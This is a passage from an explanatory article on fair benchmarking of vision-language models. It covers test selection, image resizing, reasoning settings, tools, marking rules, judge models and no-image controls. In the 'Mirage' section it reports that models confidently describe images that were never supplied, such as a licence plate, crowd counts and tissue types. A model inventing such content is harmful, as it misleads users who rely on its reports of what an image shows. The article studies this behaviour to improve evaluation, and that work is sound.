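- For grouping, the software picks a point on an object and asks which neighbouring superpixels belong to the same object, adding them until the model finds no more.
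- For depth, the model sees pairs of superpixels and says which is further from the camera. An algorithm then finds the overall ranking that best fits all these answers. The same approach gives the direction that each surface faces.

The chain itself loses some precision, since a superpixel can straddle the edge of an object. The researchers therefore also ran the specialist models under the chain's limits. These are the main results:

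| Task and measure | Specialist | Specialist with the chain's limits | GPT-4o | o4-mini | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification, % correct | 90.9 | – | 77.2 | 55.9 | 74.8 | 73.9 | 62.9 |
| Detection, average precision | 91.3 | 90.1 | 60.6 | 42.9 | 44.2 | 39.8 | 31.7 |
| Segmentation, % overlap | 65.5 | 60.6 | 44.9 | 39.2 | 43.0 | 40.5 | 32.1 |
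| Grouping, % overlap | 80.9 | 72.4 | 59.1 | 46.0 | 55.3 | 44.1 | 41.7 |
| Depth, % of pairs correct | – | 93.7 | 70.6 | 74.1 | 71.1 | 66.8 | 68.1 |
| Surface direction, left to right, correlation | 0.80 | 0.64 | −0.14 | 0.22 | −0.39 | −0.17 | −0.19 |

Overlap is the area the predicted and true regions share, divided by the area they cover together. In the detection row, a box counts as correct if its overlap with the true box is at least 50%. Two open models, Qwen2-VL and Llama 3.2, scored slightly higher than Claude on detection and segmentation but well below it on classification and grouping.

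None of the models came close to the specialists. GPT-4o did best of them on the four semantic tasks, which test what things are and which parts belong together. All the models did worse on the geometric tasks, depth and surface direction. The raw scores understate this difference somewhat, because guessing gets about half of the depth pairs right, and the score with a blank image was 54.2%. GPT-4o closed 41% of the gap between that score and the score of the specialist working under the chain's limits. By the same calculation, it closed 67% of the gap on detection and 74% on segmentation.

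The negative correlations in the last row mean that most of the models tended to confuse surfaces facing left with surfaces facing right. GPT-4V and Gemini had similar trouble with left and right in the 2023 examples. The reasoning models o1 and o3, which the researchers tested on a smaller set of images, were much better than GPT-4o at geometry and slightly better on most semantic tasks.

When the researchers simply asked GPT-4o for the coordinates of a box, its detection score was 17.7 instead of 60.6. That score alone would have suggested that the model could hardly locate anything. A better chain might exist, so this one may still understate what the models can do. But the detection images contained at most one object of each kind, which made the task easier than usual. The depth and surface results rest on only 100 images.

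The ranking is now out of date. In *Hard Vision, Easy Vision* (September 2026), Rasheed, Kurpath and colleagues found that GPT-6 Astra beat the specialist they used for object detection but was still well behind a specialist on depth. The gap between semantic and geometric tasks seen in earlier models remains.

### When a test stops separating models

A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so high that it no longer separates them. MMMU was moving in that direction within months. The best score rose from 56.8% for GPT-4V in November 2023 to 69.1% for GPT-4o in May 2024. MMMU-Pro restored some room at the top, but not for long:

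| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro, September 2024 | GPT-4o: 51.9 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet: 51.5 | Gemini 1.5 Pro: 46.9 |
| MMMU-Pro, September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra: 86.8 | Claude Fable 5: 81.2 | Gemini 3.1 Pro: 80.5 |

The 2026 figures are the "scientific reasoning" scores reported by Rasheed and colleagues. They almost certainly come from MMMU-Pro, the only general college-exam set on their list, though perhaps not from the same mix of formats. Astra scored above the 85.4% that Yue and colleagues estimated for the best human experts. The other five models all scored between 80.5% and 82.3%, a difference of about 31 questions out of 1,730. MMMU-Pro could still distinguish Astra from the others, but it had become a poor way to choose between Claude and Gemini.

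A test can saturate well below 100%, because some of the answers in its key are wrong or debatable. When Masry and colleagues checked 500 ChartQA questions, they found that two workers had given the same answer to only 79% of them, even allowing for typos and differences in wording. The researchers settled the disagreements themselves and may sometimes have been wrong. By June 2024, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had scored 90.8% on ChartQA, a level at which a model may raise its score further by matching mistakes in the answer key.

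Testers eventually drop saturated benchmarks. Of the five image benchmarks that appeared in both Google's and Anthropic's tables in 2023 and 2024, only MathVista is among the 55 that Rasheed and colleagues used.

### Who picks the tests

A company decides which results to publish when it releases a model, and outsiders can't see which tests it ran and left out. This selection can make a model look better than an equally good rival. Suppose two models are equally good, so that each of eight tests is a coin flip between them. A company that publishes the five results most favourable to its own model will show it winning 3.8 of them on average, while five tests chosen without regard to the results would show it winning 2.5. Anthropic may have had good reasons for leaving out three of Google's eight image benchmarks, but readers can't tell from its table.

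Researchers tend to do the opposite and look for tests that models fail. Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues left standard eye charts out of BlindTest, partly because GPT-4o already did very well on them. Rasheed and colleagues say they prioritized benchmarks with "meaningful headroom". This is sensible, since easy tests don't distinguish between models. But it makes the models as a group look worse than they are, because the average leaves out tasks they have mastered.

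Choosing questions that a model gets wrong can also distort the ranking. Suppose two models each answer 60% of a pool of questions correctly, and their mistakes are independent. If a researcher keeps only the questions that the first model gets wrong, that model will score 0% on the test and the second will still score 60%. Real models share many of their mistakes, so the effect is smaller in practice, but a model used to filter the questions still starts at a disadvantage.

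Even without filtering, the choice of task can reverse the ranking of two models. GPT-4o beat Gemini 1.5 Pro on seven established benchmarks but scored eight points lower on BlindTest. The choice also affects the size of a lead. In the September 2026 comparison, Astra was 0.6 points ahead of the next model at reading text and 13.6 points ahead on visual logic puzzles.

### What to look for in a test

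A test needs to be hard enough that the best current score leaves room for improvement, but not so hard that models all score near the bottom, as they did on ZeroBench at first. A tester can check this by running two or three models on a small sample before paying for the whole test.

Private test questions are valuable because a model may have trained on public ones. Wang and colleagues took 174 questions from older chart benchmarks and wrote new questions about the same charts. Sphinx V2, an open model, scored 63.2% on the original questions but 28.7% on the new ones, while the closed models' scores hardly changed. Sphinx had trained on questions from the same sources, so its original score was a poor measure of how well it would handle new questions.

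MMMU, MathVista and CharXiv all have test sets with private answers, but many comparisons don't use them. The overall MMMU scores in Google's and Anthropic's tables came from the 900 validation questions, whose answers are public. Keeping the answers private gives only partial protection, because testers still have to send the questions to the company's servers.

The human score should come from people who answered the same items under similar conditions. The published baselines vary widely in this respect:

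| Benchmark | Human score | How the researchers got it |
|---|---|---|
| MMMU | 76.2–88.6% | 90 college seniors answered the validation questions in their own subjects, with textbooks but no internet |
| MMMU-Pro | 73.0–85.4% | Estimated from the MMMU results |
| MathVista | 60.3% | Crowdworkers with at least a high-school diploma had 20 minutes for five questions |
| CharXiv, reasoning | 80.5% | People got the same questions, instructions and marking as the models |
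| BlindTest | 100% | Assumed |

A model that scores 65% on MathVista has outscored crowdworkers who were working in a hurry, a much lower standard than outscoring mathematicians. CharXiv has the most reliable human baseline of the five, although Wang and colleagues suspect that marking errors and careless mistakes lowered it.

The test should also resemble the intended use. A company that wants to process invoices will learn more from DocVQA than from MMMU, but DocVQA consists largely of typed and printed pages from the last century, and its questions rarely call for arithmetic. A few hundred of the company's own invoices, with answers its staff have checked, would make a better test than either. No model is likely to have been trained on them, and the errors would be the kind the company would face in practice.

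## Running the models and marking their answers on equal terms

After choosing the questions, a tester must decide how large the images should be, how long the models may reason, whether they may use tools, and how to mark their replies. Some of these decisions can change which model ranks first.

### Image size

Anthropic gained three to four points on AI2D by enlarging some of the diagrams so that their longer side was 800 pixels. Enlarging a picture adds no information, but it spreads the picture over more patches. Under Anthropic's current rule, a diagram of 400 by 300 pixels becomes 165 tokens and one of 800 by 600 becomes 638, so each token covers less of the diagram. Anthropic's table doesn't show whether GPT-4V or Gemini would have gained as much from the same enlargement.

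Very large images can cause trouble too. *GPT 5.6 Sol is the best "vision" model OpenAI ever released* (Skalski, July 2026) describes Roboflow's tests of OpenAI's new models. When asked to draw boxes around objects, GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes put them in seemingly random places, often in straight rows that matched nothing in the picture. Skalski reports that OpenAI looked at the examples and confirmed that Sol becomes less stable on images of about 2,000 by 2,000 pixels or more, especially at low reasoning effort. More reasoning helps but costs more, so Skalski recommends shrinking or cropping large images first.

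The detail setting, which controls how far a company shrinks an image, can have a much larger effect. OpenRouter's *Choosing the Optimal Image Input Detail Level in LLMs* gives results for five models on 1,730 MMMU-Pro questions, each presented entirely as a picture. OpenRouter resells access to other companies' models. It ran every model at low detail and again at automatic detail:

| Model | Low detail, % correct | Automatic detail, % correct |
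|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 65.2 | 79.0 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 46.1 | 55.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | 40.1 | 57.5 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 77.9 | 80.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 75.5 | 78.4 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro beat GPT-5.5 by 10.3 points at low detail and lost to it by 0.6 at automatic detail. Much of this is probably because the two companies define "low" differently. OpenAI gives the model a 512-by-512-pixel version of the image, while Google sets a token budget. Low detail also raised GPT-5.5's average cost per question from 4.5 to 5.1 cents, because the model reasoned for longer. The effect of low detail would probably be smaller on ordinary photographs, because here the shrinking also blurred the text of the question.

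Besides the resizing rules described earlier, Anthropic and OpenAI set some further limits:

- **Anthropic.** Anthropic shrinks images for models before Claude 4.7 to at most 1,568 pixels on the long edge and 1,568 tokens. For all models, it rejects images with a side of more than 8,000 pixels and applies a stricter limit to requests with more than 20 images. A tester can also ask it to reject oversized images instead of shrinking them, which prevents an unnoticed loss of detail.
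- **OpenAI.** OpenAI resizes images according to the model and the detail setting, then rejects any that still exceed 30,000 patches. OpenAI's *Image input token and cost calculator* gives the example of a 6,000-by-6,000 image sent to GPT-5.6. At "original" detail it makes 35,344 patches, which is too many. At "high" detail it makes 2,500, which corresponds to about 1,600 by 1,600 pixels.

OpenAI and Anthropic also resized images differently at the time of the first comparisons. A developer in the OpenAI forum thread *Resize parameter for gpt-4-vision-preview* wrote that OpenAI first fitted a high-detail image into a square of 2,048 pixels, then shrank its short side to 768. Anthropic shrank images for Claude 3 to at most 1,568 pixels on the long edge and about 1,600 tokens. By these rules, a letter-size page scanned at 1,700 by 2,200 pixels would have reached GPT-4V at 768 by 994 and Claude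 3 at roughly 940 by 1,220, making small print about a fifth smaller for GPT-4V.

A tester who wants to compare understanding can use images of no more than about 1,000 by 1,000 pixels, which current Claude and GPT models can receive at full size, though Gemini will still fit them to its token budget. A buyer with large scans to process would do better to send the originals, because the way a model shrinks images is part of the service they would be paying for.

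### Prompts and coordinates

Giving every model the same prompt can put one of them at a disadvantage. Skalski found that GPT-5.6 located objects best when the prompt asked for coordinates in pixels, with the horizontal value first. Gemini 3.5 Flash did best with the vertical value first and both values on a scale from 0 to 1,000. Using the wrong format lowered GPT-5.6's mean average precision, the usual detection score out of 100, by about 15 points. That would be about a third of the 46.2 that Sol scored with the right format.

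Claude's pixel coordinates also need to be converted, because they refer to the image after resizing. If a screenshot 3,840 pixels wide is resized to 2,576, a point that Claude places at 2,000 is at about 2,981 in the original. A harness that doesn't convert the coordinates will mark a correct box as wrong.

It is better to give each model the prompt format that suits it, as long as the tester puts equal effort into finding that format for every model. The tester should try out formats on images that are not in the test, because tuning a prompt on the test questions will inflate the score.

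### Reasoning effort

Most current models let the user choose how much they reason before answering. Rasheed and colleagues compared GPT-6 Astra's performance at each higher reasoning setting with its performance at the low one on three tasks: reasoning about positions in a flat image, detecting objects in three dimensions, and segmentation.

More reasoning brought Astra level with the reference systems on flat spatial reasoning and 3D detection. This suggests that a model may recognise an object straight away but need more reasoning to work out its position, size and orientation. Segmentation also improved, but the gains levelled off at the higher settings. The cost rose by up to 13.22 times, sometimes for only a small improvement. A fair test of the highest setting would therefore compare it with a majority vote over 13 low-effort answers, which could cost about the same.

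Rasheed and colleagues also wrote that the extra reasoning did not close the gap with the specialist model on segmentation. Yet in their main results, Astra beat that specialist by 4.3 points. This may be because some of their runs used tools to produce the outlines, but they don't say which runs the main score came from.

Using the same setting name for every model does not guarantee equal treatment, because each company decides what "high" means. Some companies offer no such setting. Models can also do very different amounts of work under the same setting name. In OpenRouter's test with detail set to automatic, Gemini 3.1 Pro used an average of 6,964 reasoning tokens per request and GPT-5.5 used 730. Their scores were almost the same, but Gemini cost 11.1 cents per question and GPT-5.5 cost 4.5 cents.

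Rasheed and colleagues ran each model at its strongest suitable setting. This is a good way to find out what the models can do, but it favours companies that offer a very slow and expensive mode. Comparing models at equal cost is fairer from a buyer's point of view, but prices reflect business decisions as well as computing costs, so a price cut could change the ranking even if the models stayed the same. Testing each model at two or three settings and plotting score against cost avoids having to choose between these approaches. If there is only enough money to test one setting, the most defensible choice is equal cost for a buyer's guide and the strongest setting for a study of what is possible.

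### Tools

Models can also use tools, such as a program that crops and enlarges part of an image. Rasheed and colleagues ran Astra with and without tools on text-reading and counting tasks, at a very high effort setting. Tools added between 4% and 20% to the cost, much less than extra reasoning did. They helped with counting, charts, documents and finding regions in medical images. To count objects, the model marked each one and then counted the marks.

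A better answer is useful to the user however the model got it, but tools make it harder to say what the score measures. A model asked to mark everything that changed between two photographs can write a few lines of code that subtract one from the other, and get a good result without using its own vision on either. It can also call a specialist model to outline objects. The score then partly measures the tool, or the model's skill in choosing it.

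Tang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *MarrBench*, removed this shortcut. Their benchmark has 54 classic vision tasks, such as tracing edges, outlining cells under a microscope, and working out the shape of a room behind its furniture. On most of them, the model must produce a complete map of the image. Each task works as follows:

1. The model looks at the image through a viewing tool. It can crop, enlarge, change the contrast or add a grid with coordinates.
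2. It writes a program that draws the answer. The program runs in a separate environment that contains no images, so its code cannot read the pixels.
3. The model can lay its drawing over the original image, look at the result and correct the program.
4. When it finishes, the harness runs the program again from scratch, still without the image, and marks only that output. A check rejects programs that contain a hidden copy of the image or huge blocks of data.

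Everything the drawing shows about the image must therefore have passed through the model's own view of it.

The marking uses 242 checks, two to five for each task. Each check measures an error e and gives credit on a sliding scale:

credit = (z − e) / (z − f), kept between 0 and 1,

where f is the largest error that still earns full credit and z is the error at which credit reaches zero. If f were 2 pixels and z were 10, an error of 4 pixels would earn (10 − 4) / (10 − 2) = 0.75. Some checks also reduce the credit for one-sided strategies, such as marking nearly everything as an edge in order to miss none.

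Tang and colleagues tested the marking before they ran the models. A correct program scored 100 on each of the 40 tasks that had one, and answers that ignored the image averaged 0.6. They also found and fixed 12 faults. In one task, the files listed video frames in an order related to time, and using that order could earn 28.9 points.

Here are the results for all ten models:

| Model | Reasoning setting | Score out of 100 | 95% confidence interval | Coarse credit minus pixel-level credit |
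|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | High | 65.2 | 56.3–73.9 | 24.6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Adaptive, up to high | 60.2 | 51.3–69.2 | 19.2 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | High | 60.2 | 51.3–69.2 | 14.0 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | High | 37.8 | 30.7–45.2 | 35.8 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | High | 28.9 | 22.2–36.0 | 36.4 |
| Kimi K3 | High | 27.1 | 20.8–33.8 | 25.5 |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | On | 27.0 | 18.8–35.8 | 14.9 |
| Grok 4.7 | High | 24.0 | 18.3–29.9 | 35.7 |
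| Doubao Seed 2.1 Pro | High | 12.6 | 9.0–16.9 | 26.6 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | High | 12.1 | 8.0–16.7 | 16.8 |

The confidence interval is a range that reflects the uncertainty from using a limited number of tasks. The intervals of the top three overlap too much for the test to rank those three against each other. The 22-point drop from them to Qwen is much clearer.

The last column compares two kinds of check within the same tasks. Coarse checks test whether the model got the general content right, and pixel-level checks test whether it drew that content in exactly the right place. Every model did better on the coarse checks, by 14.0 to 36.4 points. On a microscope image with 11 glands, Gemini, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude traced all of them, while Qwen drew 12 straight strips in roughly the right area. Traditional image-processing programs showed almost no gap (−2.1 points), so the scoring does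 not automatically produce one.

The gap may have causes other than poor sight. A model might see an outline clearly but fail to remember it or turn it into code, and Tang and colleagues say their test can't separate failures of sight, memory and coding. Some models also had trouble with the procedure. DeepSeek typically wrote its first program at step 53 of 63 and formally submitted its work on only 26% of tasks, though the harness still marked the last program DeepSeek had written. MarrBench removes the help of image-reading tools, but it also requires programming skill and persistence, which a simple question about a picture does not.

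Most tasks also have only one test input, and each model tried each task once. On the three layout tasks, Gemini averaged 94.7 and GPT-6.1 Sol 68.7. In one of them, GPT-6.1 Sol labelled headings as body text and so scored 18.0 to Gemini's 99.3. Without that task, GPT-6.1 Sol would be slightly ahead. After the main runs, Tang and colleagues gave more weight to pixel-level accuracy, which lowered every score by 1.8 to 6.0 points but did not change the ranking of the ten models.

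### Exact match and more forgiving rules

The simplest way to mark a model's answer is by exact match, the rule that would have rejected GPT-4V's full-sentence answer about sailboats. It costs little to run, and anyone can repeat the marking.

ChartQA uses relaxed accuracy because people can't read exact values off most charts. A number counts as correct if it is within 5% of the stored answer, while words have to match exactly. If a bar stands for 50, anything from 47.5 to 52.5 is correct. The rule works badly when the answer is a year. If the answer is 2016, the 5% margin runs from 1916 to 2116, so a model that answers 1950 is marked correct.

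DocVQA uses average normalised Levenshtein similarity (ANLS), which gives partial credit for small spelling or text-recognition errors. The Levenshtein distance d is the number of characters that someone would have to insert, delete or replace to turn the reply into the stored answer. If L is the length of the longer of the two, the score for a question is

1 − d / L if d / L is below 0.5, and 0 otherwise.

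When there are several acceptable answers, the best match counts. The final score is the average over all the questions.

If the stored answer is "80202", ANLS gives the incorrect reply "80207" a score of 0.8, because one character out of five is wrong. The correct reply "The ZIP code is 80202" scores 0, because 16 of its 21 characters are extra. Testers using ANLS should therefore tell every model to reply with only the answer. Because ANLS gives partial credit, Claude 3 Opus's score of 89.3 on DocVQA in Anthropic's 2024 table does not mean that it answered 89.3% of the questions correctly.

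### Finding the answer, and counting refusals

Multiple-choice questions avoid most of these problems, but the harness still has to find the chosen letter in the reply. *MMBU* (D'Cunha, Lozano and colleagues, 2026), a large benchmark of medical and biological images, uses a fixed program that looks for a labelled answer, then for formatting marks and valid option letters. If the program finds no valid option, the reply counts as wrong.

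Counting unreadable replies as wrong applies the same rule to every model, but a model that can answer correctly will lose points if it ignores the requested format. That may be useful to a company that plans to feed the replies into other software. For a comparison of visual understanding, the tester should report the number of unreadable replies separately and look at a sample of them. If 2% of one model's replies are unreadable and 10% of another's are, a better extraction program might change the result.

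Refusals need the same care. GPT-4V scored zero for identifying celebrities on MME because it refused to answer, and Claude also refuses to name people in images, according to Anthropic's current documentation. A tester who leaves such questions out should do so for every model, because leaving out only the ones a particular model refused would give each model a different test.

In its Claude 3 report, Anthropic used a more informative method for some text questions, counting correct answers, wrong answers and "I don't know" responses separately. The same three counts would be useful for image tests, because a response that a blurred invoice is unreadable is safer than an invented total.

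### Multiple choice against free answers

Offering a list of options makes a question easier because the model can guess and because the list shows what kind of answer is expected. D'Cunha and colleagues measured the combined effect by asking 21 models the same questions with and without options. They report F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines the share of a model's answers that are right with the share of the right answers it finds. On questions with a single answer, F1 is close to ordinary accuracy. Across three kinds of classification task, the average F1 was about 0.19 lower without options.

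For questions about a whole image, the average F1 fell from 0.308 with multiple choice to 0.067 with free answers. Random guessing scored 0.199 on the multiple-choice version, so it probably explains a large part of the drop. If F1 behaves like accuracy here, removing the benefit of guessing would lower the score from 0.308 to about 0.136, which is roughly 70% of the drop. The rest could come from the hints in the options, the difficulty of naming something unprompted, or strict marking of the free answers.

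The change of format also rearranged the ranking of the five commercial models in that part of the study:

| Model | Multiple choice, F1 | Free answers, F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.478 | 0.128 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 0.398 | 0.067 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.386 | 0.082 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.377 | 0.084 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.328 | 0.088 |

GPT-5.4 mini drops from second place to last, and Haiku rises from last to second. The middle positions in the right-hand column are too close to rank, but the gap between GPT-5.4 mini and Haiku is larger than the margins of error in both columns. The free answers are more relevant to a hospital that wants software to name what is in a scan, because the software won't have four options to choose from.

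### Judge models and rubrics

Free-form answers take a lot of work to mark by hand, and string matching fails when a model writes "heart attack" and the answer key has "myocardial infarction". Testers often use a judge model instead, which is an AI model that marks other models' answers. The main MMBU tests used Qwen3-32B as the judge. It received the model's reply and the answer from the key, but not the image, and was told to be strict about details such as left and right, severity, and whether a condition was present.

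Judge models tend to favor longer answers, answers from their own family of models and, when comparing two answers, the one in a particular position. In a separate part of the MMBU study, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 marked the free answers, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 came first with an average accuracy of 45.3%, ahead of GPT-6 Astra with 42.5%. This lead doesn't depend on Sonnet 5 favoring a model from its own family, because Opus 5.5 also beat Astra on all four multiple-choice tasks, which a fixed program can mark.

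A rubric limits the judge's freedom by splitting one broad judgement into many small ones. Wei, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *PerceptionRubrics*, asked 25 models to describe 1,038 crowded images, including documents, charts and app screens. For each image, the judge checks the description against about ten statements and marks each one true or false. There are two types:

- "Must-right" statements cover essential facts. For a phone's settings page, they might require the description to give the page title and to say which tab is selected.
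- "Easy-wrong" statements cover details that other models had missed or invented. They can also forbid something, such as mentioning a dog when the picture contains only a cat.

The score for an image is

S = G × (c / k),

where G is 1 if the description passes every must-right statement and 0 if it fails any of them, c is the number of easy-wrong statements it passes, and k is the number of such statements. A description that gets all the essentials and five of six details scores 83%. If it misses one essential fact, it scores 0, even if everything else is perfect.

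Wei and colleagues argue that this matches how people react to errors, since one wrong digit can make a financial table useless. The argument is persuasive for wrong digits but less so for omissions. Someone who asks for a description of a settings page may not care if the description leaves out the bar at the bottom.

The rule also changes the ranking. On the easy-wrong details alone, ByteDance's Seed-1.8 beat GPT-5.5, 71.9% to 69.5%. With the must-right condition added, GPT-5.5 was ahead, 55.2% to 54.3%.

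GPT-5.5 passed 93% of the individual must-right statements but got all of them right for only 78% of images. Wei and colleagues call this kind of difference a "reliability gap" and see it as a sign that models lack consistent perception. But independent errors could explain most of it. With about 3.9 such statements per image, a model that passes each one 93% of the time would pass them all about 76% of the time if its errors were independent. The 78% figure still matters more to a user who needs every fact to be right.

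To show that the scores match human judgement, Wei and colleagues compared them with the ranking on Vision Arena, a voting site. The two rankings of five models were identical, and the correlation between the scores was 0.92. This is encouraging, but five models are few, and their rubric scores were spread widely, from 12.6% for GPT-4o to 60.8% for GPT-5.4. Votes on whole replies also can't show whether the judge marked individual statements as a careful person would.

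They also checked for two of the usual problems, that scores can depend on the choice of judge and on the length of the description. Their normal judge, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, gave scores about 6% lower than GPT-5.5 did, but both ranked three models in the same order. Those models were at least 15 points apart, so this is weak evidence that the judges would agree on models with closer scores. Length had almost no effect on the scores of Gemini 3.1 Pro's descriptions and a weak effect on those of Kimi K2.6 (a correlation of 0.17).

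The source of the statements is a more serious concern. Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 and Seed-1.8 wrote the reference descriptions together, people checked them, and Gemini 3 Pro then wrote the statements. Whatever these models tend to notice was more likely to become a requirement, which may help newer models from the same families. Seed and Gemini models took the top four places, though they may just be better. The judge sees only text, so it can't correct mistakes in the reference. The human checkers caught some, including a draft's description of the dust behind a racing car as part of its bodywork.

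The best check on a judge is to have people mark a random sample of the same replies, without knowing which model wrote them, and to publish how often they agree with the judge on each model's replies. A judge that is wrong 5% of the time for every model does little harm to a ranking, but one that is wrong 2% of the time for one model and 8% for another can determine which of the two ranks higher.

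### What a comparison should disclose

Readers need the following information to judge whether a comparison was fair:

- the exact name of each model, the date of the test, and whether the tester used the app or the API
- the size of the images, the detail setting, and any cropping or enlarging
- the full prompts, including any worked examples and the coordinate format
- the reasoning setting, tools, and limits on time or steps, with the average cost per question
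- the number of attempts at each question and how the tester combined them
- the marking rule, and the number of refused, unreadable and unfinished replies for each model
- the name and instructions of any judge model, and how often it agreed with human markers
- which scores the tester measured and which came from someone else's report
- the models' raw replies, so that others can mark them again.

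## Checking that the answers come from the image

A model can answer the earlier food-web question, about which animal eats only frogs, without using the drawing. Two of the four options, the grasshopper and the rabbit, eat plants, and hawks hunt many kinds of animals. A model that has learned these facts will choose the snake, and the harness will count that as a success at visual understanding.

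Testers can look for questions that a model can answer without seeing the image by running the whole test again without the images. The accuracy on this second run is the no-image score. Subtracting it from the original score gives the minimum share of questions on which the images turned a wrong answer into a right one. If a model scores 76% with images and 48% without, that minimum is 28%.

The no-image score doesn't show how often the model ignored the images when it had them. A model that can answer a question without the image may still use the image when it is provided. A stricter control replaces the correct image with a wrong one. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) uses blank images, unrelated images, and wrong images from the same field. If a model gives the same diagnosis for two X-rays that call for different diagnoses, it is not using the X-ray.

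### MMStar and the MMMU-Pro filter

*Are We on the Right Way for Evaluating Large Vision-Language Models?* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2024) reports how models scored on six popular benchmarks without the images. GPT-4V scored 53.6% on MMMU with the images and 45.1% without them, while random guessing would score 22.1%. Some questions contained their own answers, such as one about the shape of "the round dirt circle". Others needed only general knowledge, such as the name of Nebraska's capital.

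To build a new benchmark, MMStar, the researchers then gave 22,401 questions from the six benchmarks to eight text-only models and kept the 11,607 that no more than two models got right. Human reviewers chose 1,500 of these for the finished test. The best of 22 text-only models scored 26.4% on it, close to the chance level of 24.6%.

The filter removed 48% of the questions, probably many of them because of lucky guesses. If all eight models had guessed at random among four options, three or more would have been right on about 32% of the questions. Losing good questions this way did little harm because the researchers had far more than they needed.

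Refusals can distort the control in the other direction, making a model that often refuses to answer without an image seem to depend on images more than it does. Without images, GPT-4 Turbo scored 10.1% on SEED, a benchmark of general photographs, where chance was 24.3%. It scored 26.8% once the researchers added two worked examples to the prompt to reduce refusals.

Yue and colleagues used a stricter filter for MMMU-Pro. They gave each MMMU question to four text-only models, ten times each, and required an answer even if a model responded that it needed the image. They then dropped every question that at least three of the four models got right more than five times. One MMMU question shows a cartoon and asks who most strongly supported the Grange. Llama 3 70B identified the Grange as a farmers' organisation from the text alone and chose "Western farmers". The researchers sampled 1,800 of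 the remaining questions, and experts removed 70 of these because they had no clear connection to their images.

Luck affects this filter much less. A model that picks at random among four options each time will be right at least six times out of ten on only about 2% of questions, and three models will almost never do so on the same question. Even if every model repeated its first pick all ten times, luck would remove only about 5% of the questions. But the filter could only detect questions that the text-only models of 2024 could answer, and later models could answer more without the image.

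### The "Mirage" study

The best-known study of this problem is *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026). The Stanford team first wrote 200 questions about images that did not exist and sent them to models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Each model confidently described the missing image more than 60% of the time on average. The researchers call such an answer a mirage. Gemini 3 Pro, for example, reported a Texas licence plate and a crowd of 98 people. Asked to identify a tissue sample, GPT-5 answered kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered heart muscle.

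Miah, Haque and colleagues (2026) found in *Detect Before You Leap* that 14 models answered without relevant visual evidence in 57.3% to 75.0% of cases. If a test harness fails to attach the images, a model may therefore still give fluent answers and get a believable score.

Asadi and colleagues then tested Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro on six benchmarks, with and without images. Three were general benchmarks, MMMU-Pro and the video tests Video-MMMU and Video-MME. The other three were medical or biological, covering radiology (VQA-RAD), microscopy (MicroVQA) and expert medical questions (MedXpertQA-MM). They divided each model's score without images by its score with images on each benchmark. The ratio averaged 70–80% for the models and ranged from 60% to 99% across the benchmarks.

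In these runs, the prompt didn't mention that the image was missing. When the researchers told GPT-5.1 that the image had been removed and asked for its best guess, its accuracy fell on all three benchmarks they tried. On MMMU-Pro, it did better without the warning in 23 of the 30 subjects, worse in five, and equally well in two. If the wording made no difference, a split this uneven would happen about once in a thousand times.

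The researchers suggest that the model uses hidden patterns in the questions when it is prompted as if an image were present, but answers more cautiously when it is told to guess. That is possible, but the second prompt also asked for a reason for the answer, so the prompts differed in more than one way. A no-image score depends on the prompt, and a filter that tells models to guess may miss some questions they can answer without images.

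The researchers also trained a small text-only model, Qwen2.5 with 3 billion parameters, on 100,000 chest X-ray questions and answers from the ReXVQA benchmark, with all the images removed. On unseen test questions, it beat the leading multimodal models and outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average. The base model came out about nine months before ReXVQA, so it is unlikely to have memorised the test.

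This result is strong evidence that ReXVQA is a poor test of reading X-rays, since the questions evidently contain clues to their answers. It is weaker evidence about the leading models, which did not get this training. The comparison with radiologists is also uneven, because the radiologists had not studied 100,000 of the benchmark's questions.

### Correcting for guessing

Lucky guesses raise the ratio that Asadi and colleagues use. Their VQA-RAD questions are all yes-or-no, so a model that guesses without the images will score about 50%. If it scores 75% with them, the ratio is 67%, even though the model got no information from the text.

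The guessing formula from earlier can be turned around to correct for this. If a is the accuracy and c the chance level, the share of questions that a model can answer without guessing is about

(a − c) / (1 − c).

In practice a model may rule out one or two options before it guesses, and the formula counts part of that as knowledge. Here is what the correction does to the MMMU-Pro results:

| Model | No-image score, % | Score with images, % | Ratio | Corrected ratio, four options | Corrected ratio, ten options |
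|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 44.6 | 81.0 | 55% | 35% | 47% |
| GPT-5.1 | 47.9 | 76.0 | 63% | 45% | 56% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49.6 | 68.0 | 73% | 57% | 67% |

The table shows two corrections because it isn't clear how many options the models had. Asadi and colleagues describe MMMU-Pro as a four-option test, but its standard version has up to ten. Their scores with images match those in Google DeepMind's table for Gemini 3 Pro to the decimal, so Asadi and colleagues may have copied them. Google DeepMind averages scores from the ten-option version and the version with the whole question in a picture, according to its *Gemini 3 Deep Think Model Evaluation* (2026). If the no-image run had only four options, the models faced an easier test without images than with them, and even the corrected ratios are too high.

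Asadi and colleagues also write that, for every model and benchmark, the no-image score was larger than the gain from adding images. On a yes/no test, this is true of any model that guesses at random without images, because it starts at 50% and can gain at most 50 points. On MMMU-Pro, correcting for four-option guessing reverses the result for Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1. The claim also conflicts with the paper's own figures for Gemini 3 Pro on two other tests. The model scored 37.9% without images on MedXpertQA-MM and gained 39.9 points with them, and it scored 32.1% without images on MicroVQA and gained 36.7 points.

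### B-Clean

To compare models on vision alone, Asadi and colleagues propose a procedure called B-Clean:

1. Run every model in the comparison on the full benchmark without images.
2. Remove every question that at least one of the models answered correctly.
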